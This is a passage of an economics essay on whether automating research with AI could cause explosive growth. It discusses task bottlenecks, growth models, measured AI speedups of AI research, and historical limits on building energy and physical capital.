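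| All equipment and materials | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% of researchers' work | 3.7 times | 6.3 times | 16 times |
| All of researchers' work | 4.8 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 90% of researchers' work and all equipment and materials | 48 times | 225 times | 3,400 times |

The paper's 225-fold speedup requires infinitely productive microscopes and particle accelerators as well as infinitely productive thinking. If the instruments stay as they are, automating 90 percent of researchers' work speeds up progress only about sixfold. Benjamin Jones similarly finds that at σ = 0.5, AI has to take over about half of human research tasks before a tenfold speedup is possible, however good it is at the tasks it does.

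His main evidence for a σ of about 0.5 is a 2019 study, written with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that the tasks were complements in every field, with a typical σ close to 0.5. But they estimated σ from differences between the people on research teams, and a weak colleague may hold back a strong one more or less than a slow experiment holds back fast thinking.

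Like Charles Jones, he points out that computers have sped up matrix inversion far more than they have sped up economics. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti combine weak links and feedback in one model. The economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, which produces ideas. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so firms hand more tasks to machines. Output then rises, and so does the research budget.

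Two runs of the model start in 2020 and set σ at 0.3. One assumes that machines keep improving as they have in the private business sector since 1950. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in computer manufacturing.

| | Like private business | Like computer manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
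| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |
| Increasing returns, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The projections are still changing. In Charles Jones's slides from May 2026, income in the slow case is 15 percent above trend in 2060, and growth in the fast case is already 13 percent in 2040.

The last row of the table explains why the two cases differ so much. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback as

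$$\Phi = \gamma\left(\theta_L + \frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,\theta_K\right)$$

Here θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which 1 percent more ideas improve people and machines, and s_K is capital's long-run share of income, about 0.36. The fraction s_K/(1 − s_K) includes the extra capital that firms build as output grows. In the slow case, θ_L is 0.5 and θ_K is 4.13, so

$$\Phi = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(0.5 + 0.57 \times 4.13) \approx 0.95$$

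If the economy had 1 percent more output to spend on research, the resulting ideas would eventually raise output by a further 0.95 percent. That increase would pay for more research, but each round would add a little less than the last. In the fast case, where θ_K is 9.96, each 1 percent leads to another 2.06 percent, and growth explodes.

Even in the slow case, if population grows 1 percent a year, the growth of income per person eventually approaches 0.95 × 1/(1 − 0.95), or 19 percent a year. Getting there takes a very long time because Φ is so close to 1. If machines improved 3.9 points a year faster than people instead of 3.6, and nothing else changed, Φ would reach 1 and growth would have no upper limit. Because such a small difference changes the outcome, we can't tell from the history of automation whether growth eventually explodes, though it does suggest that an explosion would be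 a long way off if machines kept improving at their past rate.

The long-run outcome also depends on whether machines can take over the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which 3 percent of tasks always need people. In the slow case, the two paths are almost identical for 75 years. In the fast case, income becomes infinite if machines do everything, but growth falls back to the rate at which people improve if the 3 percent remain.

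Two features of the simulations limit what they can show about AI. The fast case begins with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so its dates aren't realistic. Research in the model also uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so it becomes automated at the same pace. The model therefore can't represent an AI that takes over most software research years before any robot can rewire a house.

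### The 2026 economic scenarios

Korinek, Charles Jones and their colleagues looked only as far as 2030, calculating how much three assumed paths for AI would raise American GDP above its level without AI. GDP is 1.6 percent higher in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows 15 percent a year. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

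Faster research adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity in all three. In the model, AI doesn't change the share of GDP that goes to research, so 32 percent more GDP means 32 percent more research. With γ at about 0.35, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10 percent larger. But ideas take decades to accumulate, so by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger.

In the model, new ideas make workers more productive, but they don't make AI more capable or automate more work. This leaves out the feedback that matters most to people who expect an explosion. The scenarios set AI's progress in advance, so any help AI systems give in building their successors is already part of the assumed path, and its effect is included in the 32 percent. The model also excludes rapid progress in robotics and improvements in machines that were already doing their tasks before 2024.

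Korinek and colleagues therefore call their estimate of the research effect "likely a lower bound". It is a reasonable estimate of how much a bigger research budget could achieve in four years, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the effect of replacing the researchers.

### The case for an explosion

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields that speed up one another's progress. Better software speeds up research on chips, for example, and better chips speed up research on software. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. In the model, growth explodes if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

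Progress in several fields can accelerate when they reinforce each other, even if it would not in any of them alone. Suppose 1 percent more AI researchers eventually produce software that is 0.8 percent better and chips that are 0.3 percent better. Neither improvement alone would keep its field accelerating. But together they let a company run 1.1 percent more AI researchers, so the next round of improvements is larger than the last.

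In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research tasks elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. They report that bottlenecks don't change this result as long as automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Benjamin Jones would agree that bottlenecks disappear if machines take over the tasks that cause them, but he doubts that machines will soon do this in fields that depend on experiments.

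Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the theory, are more cautious about the effect of automating research alone. They conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would greatly raise growth in nearly every model. Automating research would speed up that change but might not be enough to cause it.

Critics argue that automation is too slow in Jones and Tonetti's model. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI systems could do much useful work, and older machines had to be designed for one task at a time. The critics therefore consider the past rate of automation a poor guide to a technology that can learn many tasks at once. One of them expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

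Jones and Tonetti's own approximation for Φ shows how much this objection matters:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5 + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}}{3}$$

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 3 percent is the starting growth of total output. With x at 1.7, the figure for private business, Φ is about 1. With x at 4, as in the computer case, it is about 2. Each additional percentage point of automation therefore adds almost 0.5 to Φ. So the critics don't need to reject weak links to expect much faster growth. They only need to be right that AI will automate tasks several times as fast as earlier machines did, including physical ones.

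### How much AI already speeds up AI research

In November 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published the most detailed study so far of AI's effect on research. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees at Anthropic. They tracked an index that combines the company's scores on many tests. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), the index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward.

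That is a 1.9-fold increase in the pace of progress, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the increase, but ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that the evidence for this is missing from the public version.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, calculate from this that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Before the study, even the one who expected this soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

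Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026) judges in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently" do so.

This is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, though the size of the effect is uncertain. A test index has no natural unit, so a gain of 29 points a year may not represent twice as many ideas as a gain of 15. The 80 percent figure is a guess. And the study covers one company, whose researchers have early access to its best models and know how to use them.

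Other estimates vary even more. The AI Futures Project listed several in August, mostly for coding. An earlier METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated an average speedup of four times. People are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, so the survey deserves less weight than the measured pace of progress.

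A 1.7-fold speedup doesn't refute the bottleneck argument. At σ = 0.5, Benjamin Jones's model gives that speedup if AI quadruples productivity at tasks that took 47 percent of the research budget, or if it eliminates the cost of tasks that took 23 percent. In the first case, further improvement at the same tasks could still double the pace of research, to about 3.5 times its original rate. In the second, research could speed up further only if AI took over new tasks.

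The next few years should help to distinguish these possibilities, because the speedup should keep growing if feedback is strong, but level off even as AI improves if the remaining tasks are serious bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But bottlenecks may be hard to see while AI is still taking over the easier tasks, and the public can't check the material that Anthropic had redacted.

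### From theorems to laboratories

The most impressive results have been in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Outside experts accepted that proof, though Douglas, Gross and colleagues said it gave too little credit to the human work it built on (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

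These proofs show that AI can do extremely difficult research, at least with some human guidance. Benjamin Jones had already named pure mathematics and software design as fields where superhuman intelligence could multiply progress enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a finished proof. The proofs are therefore poor evidence of how much AI could speed up drug development or particle physics, where Jones expected only modest gains.

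AI research is a more informative case, because its experiments need expensive chips and take time. The acceleration at Anthropic suggests that better thinking can speed up a field even when experiments remain costly. But a company can run a software experiment automatically and copy the result at once, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

Suppose a hypothetical drug takes ten years to develop, with two spent on reasoning and design and eight on laboratory work and trials. If AI reduces the two years to nothing, the drug arrives in eight years, and development is 1.25 times as fast. If costs are split in the same proportions and σ is 0.5, Benjamin Jones's formula gives a larger speedup, 1.56, because the laboratory can spend what it saves on more experiments. More experiments may produce more drugs, but they don't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for three years.

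Better thinking can also make each experiment more useful. If one drug candidate in ten succeeds and AI raises that to one in five, the same number of trials yields twice as many drugs. This is the best reason to expect more from AI in experimental fields than the formula implies, since the formula assumes that experiments don't become more productive. But even if every candidate succeeded, the same number of trials would yield only ten times as many drugs as today. AI could go further by replacing some experiments with simulations, but researchers would first need enough data to know when to trust the simulations.

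AI can improve one research task faster than the field around it. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the structure of proteins and earned its creators a Nobel Prize. Benjamin Jones argues that it transformed this important task but did not speed up drug design as a whole very much. We don't yet know whether AI that can also choose targets, plan experiments and interpret results will speed up drug design more.

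Uneven progress between fields would also limit growth in the wider economy, a problem Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck". By the earlier formula for free thinking, making a fifth of the economy's output free would raise total output by only 25 percent at σ = 0.5. Large and lasting growth would also require faster progress in medicine, materials, batteries and machinery, where researchers still have to build and test things.

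## How fast could energy and physical capital catch up?

Even in wartime and in fast-growing countries, energy systems and whole economies have usually taken at least five years to double. Particular machines and products have doubled every one to three years, but mostly when they started from very little or took over workers and factories from something else. The slower rate matters more here because, if thinking became abundant, the total supply of power, machines and buildings would limit output. Switching from one kind of machine to another does little to raise that total.

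The pace also depends on how much people invest. In an earlier example, free thinking raised output 19 percent at once, and 42 percent after physical capital had grown in step with output. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and growth by Ege Erdil and co-authors at Epoch AI, starts with a world capital stock of $450 trillion, yearly output of $110 trillion and depreciation of 6.5 percent. The world saves about 27 percent of its output, and most of that replaces capital that has worn out. On these figures, building half of the extra capital would take about 20 years. Building all of it would take 13 years if the world invested 35 percent of its output, and five years if it invested 50 percent (calculated here).

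### Past build-outs

The steam figures in this table are the ones Crafts used. The rest come from official American and Chinese statistics, rounded.

| Build-out | From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| British steam power, 1800–70 | 35,000 hp | 2.06 million hp | 12 years |
| Electric motors in US factories, 1899–1909 | 0.5 million hp | 4.8 million hp | 3 years |
| Electric motors in US factories, 1909–29 | 4.8 million hp | 35 million hp | 7 years |
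| All power in US factories, 1899–1929 | 10 million hp | 43 million hp | 14 years |
| US military aircraft built per year, 1940–44 | 6,000 | 96,000 | 1 year |
| US electricity generation, 1940–44 | 180 TWh | 280 TWh | 6 years |
| China's electricity generation, 2000–10 | 1,360 TWh | 4,210 TWh | 6 years |
| China's electricity generation, 2010–24 | 4,210 TWh | 10,090 TWh | 11 years |
| China's solar capacity, 2020–24 | 250 GW | 890 GW | 2 years |

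Electric motors spread through American factories quickly because they were replacing steam engines and water wheels. Total factory power grew only about as fast as British steam power had.

Productivity took even longer to rise. Thomas Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882, but manufacturing productivity didn't grow quickly until the 1920s, when it rose about 5 percent a year. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The bigger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-story buildings,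 and stop one without stopping the others.

Engineers needed time to work out these layouts, and better thinking might have shortened that part of the delay. But most firms also needed a new building, and they had little reason to abandon an old one that still worked. David calculated that the growth of motor capacity could account for about half of the acceleration in the 1920s.

American war production is the fastest case. Real GDP rose about 90 percent between 1939 and 1944, which implies a doubling time of a little over five years. However, the country began with about 17 percent of its workers unemployed and many factories partly idle, and in 1942 the government stopped civilian car production so that carmakers could build weapons. New plants still took time to reach full output. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941, delivered the first aircraft in 1942, and reached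 its target of one an hour only in 1944.

American generating capacity grew much more slowly than the aircraft industry, rising by only about a quarter between 1940 and 1945. Most of the extra wartime electricity therefore came from running existing power stations harder, which is a one-time gain.

China had less slack and sustained its expansion for longer. It tripled its electricity supply in ten years while investing between about 35 and 47 percent of GDP. It was copying power station designs from other countries, so a shortage of ideas does not explain why supply took six years to double.

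### A "horsepower explosion"

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power grew dramatically, but so did farming, transport, finance and cities, and he thinks these changes may have mattered just as much. He does expect explosive growth from AI, but through many changes at once.

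The historical cases mostly support him. British steam power grew nearly 60-fold between 1800 and 1870, but it added little to productivity growth before 1830. American factories had to be rebuilt before electric motors were much more useful than the engines they replaced. In China, electricity grew alongside steel, roads, housing and exports, so it would be misleading to attribute the whole boom to electricity.

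The war is a partial exception because output doubled quickly using a single generation's factories and skills. But planners moved labor, steel, machine tools and transport at the same time, which is the kind of broad change Besiroglu has in mind.

Unlike steam engines, machine cognition can work directly on the things that hold it back, for example by designing a cheaper electrical transformer or planning a factory. Steam engines helped to supply their own fuel by draining coal mines and hauling coal, but they couldn't design a better boiler. The comparison with steam is still a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone will transform the economy, but this difference makes it a weaker reason to expect the rest of the economy to catch up as slowly as it did in the nineteenth century.

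### Machines that build machines

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that a much faster build-out could happen in three stages. In the first, AI tells human workers what to do and how to do it. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories, so the whole system could copy itself about once a year. The third stage, which is far more speculative, relies on microscopic machines that might copy themselves within days or weeks.

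Only the first stage bears on what cognition alone can do, and a tenfold gain there looks too high. Wartime shipyards offer a useful comparison because they trained inexperienced workers to follow carefully planned steps. The first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took 244 days to build in 1941, and by 1943 the average was about six weeks. But the labor needed per ship fell by only a little more than half. The economist Peter Thompson found that new equipment in the yards explained much of the improvement that others had credited to learning. AI could give better instructions than a wartime foreman, but a tenfold increase in output would also need far more materials and energy, and machines that could handle them.

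*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more detailed calculation for the second stage. It uses the US government's input–output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry uses. From these, Binder works out how quickly the economy could grow if robots did all the work and its output were reinvested. The economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

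Robots would add little to the cost. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the price of robots and chips would barely slow the expansion.

We can check Binder's one-year doubling time against GATE's numbers. If the world reinvested all of its output and never ran short of labor, its capital would grow by about 18 percent a year (110/450, or 24 percent, minus 6.5 percent for wear) and double in roughly four years. To double in one year, an economy needs capital worth only about 1.3 years of output, whereas the world has about four. Binder's automated economy can operate with much less capital per unit of output because it mostly makes machinery, materials and energy, and has little need for the homes, shops and offices that make up a large part of today's capital.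 His estimate is therefore plausible for a specialized industrial sector, but not for the economy as a whole.

Starting from today's economy also takes longer. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation first doubles in about four years, then doubles again in two. Even four years would be faster than any electricity system in the table. Binder's tables also describe industries as they were in 2017, when a company could order more copper or cement without noticeably affecting the supply. He acknowledges that the calculation ignores the rising cost of extracting raw materials, although mining is only about 1 percent of output.

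### What GATE assumes

GATE also predicts rapid growth, but it leaves out most of the physical limits. The model links spending on computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, and reinvests part of the extra output in chips and research. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), reports predicted growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent a year during automation. It also reports that investment in computing would rise above 10 percent of world GDP, about 50 times its level when the model was announced.

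*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a model in which growth exceeds 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. The default settings gave 23 percent growth in 2027, which the article calls "far too aggressive to be plausible", and implied that the world should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Growth is still 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, even if investors are cautious, workers can't change tasks and companies capture only part of the benefit from their research. At 12 percent a year, output doubles in about six years, as China's electricity supply did after 2000.

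The model does make rapid construction more expensive. The total cost of adding an amount of capital I in a year is

$$\text{cost} = I + \frac{a\,I^2}{2K}$$

where K is the existing capital stock and a is one year by default. If the world spent an amount equal to its whole capital stock in one year, about 73 percent would become new capital and the rest would be lost. (The paper's own explanation, that around 70 percent is lost, seems to reverse the two shares.) But that would take four years of world output. If the world spent half of one year's output, it would lose only about 5 percent, so this cost hardly slows the model down.

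A bigger problem is that GATE doesn't distinguish physical tasks from cognitive ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that software in the model can replace people at any task, even though many tasks would need robots. The model also has no separate electricity supply. Its forecasts therefore describe an economy that already has the physical capital and energy supply needed to complement machine cognition, so they are poor evidence about how long those would take to build.

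### Energy that can grow

Over longer periods, the source of energy also matters. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) adds energy to a standard growth model and compares energy sources by what it takes to produce more of them.

Wood and crops are harvested energy, and they need land, which doesn't grow. If the population grows, each person has less land and therefore less energy. Income per person then grows at

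$$g_y = \frac{g_A - \alpha_E\,\phi_R\,g_L}{\alpha_L + \alpha_E(\phi_L + \phi_R)}$$

where g_A is the growth of technology and g_L that of population. α_E and α_L are the weights of energy and labor in output, and φ_R and φ_L are the weights of land and labor in producing energy. Suppose energy has a weight of 0.5 in output, land has a weight of 0.4 in energy, and the population grows 0.5 percent a year. Technology then has to improve 0.1 percent a year just to keep income per person from falling.

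People can open more coal mines by using more labor, capital and energy, so the supply of energy from coal can keep up with population as long as there are enough deposits. In Lemoine's model, income per person then holds steady without better technology, and even slow technical progress makes it rise. This supports a modest version of Wrigley's argument, in which coal removed an obstacle to growth but didn't drive growth by itself.

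Oil differs because a well needs most of its inputs at the start. After that, pressure pushes the oil out, and adding workers does little to increase the flow. If energy is essential to drilling and each well yields too little of it, the economy has to use more and more of its energy to produce energy, and income per person falls.

Solar panels are the only energy source in the model that can drive growth on their own, because factories can use energy from existing panels to make new ones. This works if either energy can replace most of the other inputs to making panels, or robots make both the panels and more robots. The panels must also produce enough energy relative to the energy used to make them.

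Suppose a solar panel generates as much energy in one year as was used to make it, and a panel factory needs only energy. If all the power went into making more panels, their number could double about every eight months. Real factories also need glass, silver, workers and equipment, and users need land and power lines. China's solar capacity doubled about every two years between 2020 and 2024, but its total electricity generation rose only about 30 percent. The model describes which kinds of growth are possible in the long run, so it does not predict when solar power could support a much larger economy.

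### Grids and equipment today

Machine cognition already depends on how fast companies can build data centers and power them. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 (reported in Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That is twice the current level and will take $4 trillion of spending, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales 2026). The projection implies a doubling time of roughly five years for one industry with plenty of money.

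The world can produce that much more electricity. China alone added an average of more than 400 terawatt-hours a year between 2010 and 2024, so it took little more than a year to add as much generation as data centers worldwide are expected to add in demand by 2030. The difficulty is delivering power to particular places. The outlook counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centers would need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak, according to a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026).

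Slow grid connections delay many projects, as do shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, which joins processors and memory into a working unit. These shortages slow both the supply of machine cognition and the growth of everything that would use it.

### What thinking can shorten

Before construction begins, engineers spend months or years on designs, site surveys and studies of how a new power station would affect the grid. AI could do much of this work in days. It could also schedule deliveries, find errors before anyone pours concrete, and help more factories make a scarce part.

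It could also get more out of existing equipment. Grids have to meet demand on the hottest and coldest days, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut back for 0.25 percent of the time. That is more than the 93 planned AI sites need combined, and achieving it depends mainly on planning and control. But the gain comes only once, as it did from running power stations harder during the war.

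Other steps take time however good the plans are. Concrete has to harden, and workers have to lay cable and wind copper coils for transformers. A mine or a transformer factory takes years to build and needs equipment from other factories that may also be short of capacity. Better designs can reduce the work and material needed, but can't eliminate them.

AI can speed up only part of the permitting process. It can write an application overnight, but officials still have to consult residents and courts still have to hear objections. Governments could shorten these steps by changing the law, as they often do in wartime, but that would be a political choice, however much AI is available.

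### When robots change the question

An AI system that guides an electrician through a headset is still a case of cognition alone, because the electrician does the physical work. Better software for an excavator that a company already owns is another. Building large numbers of new robots to do work that people used to do goes beyond cognition alone, because the supply of physical labor then grows with investment. A fixed number of workers no longer limits output.

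Binder argues that abundant physical labor would quickly follow abundant machine thinking. Operating a robot is mostly a matter of control, and people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work since the 1940s. In his view, an AI that can do every remote job can also run a robot. But he also says that current AI systems are not close to doing all human work.

Even if production started fast, robots would do only a small share of the world's work for years. Binder expects production to reach tens of millions of robots within a few years of AI that can do people's cognitive work. Thirty million robots working around the clock, each doing as much per hour as a person, would do the work of about 126 million people on 40-hour weeks, or 3.5 percent of the world's 3.6 billion workers. If the number of robots then doubled every year, they would need about five more years to match the human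 workforce, and each doubling would also require more factories and electricity.
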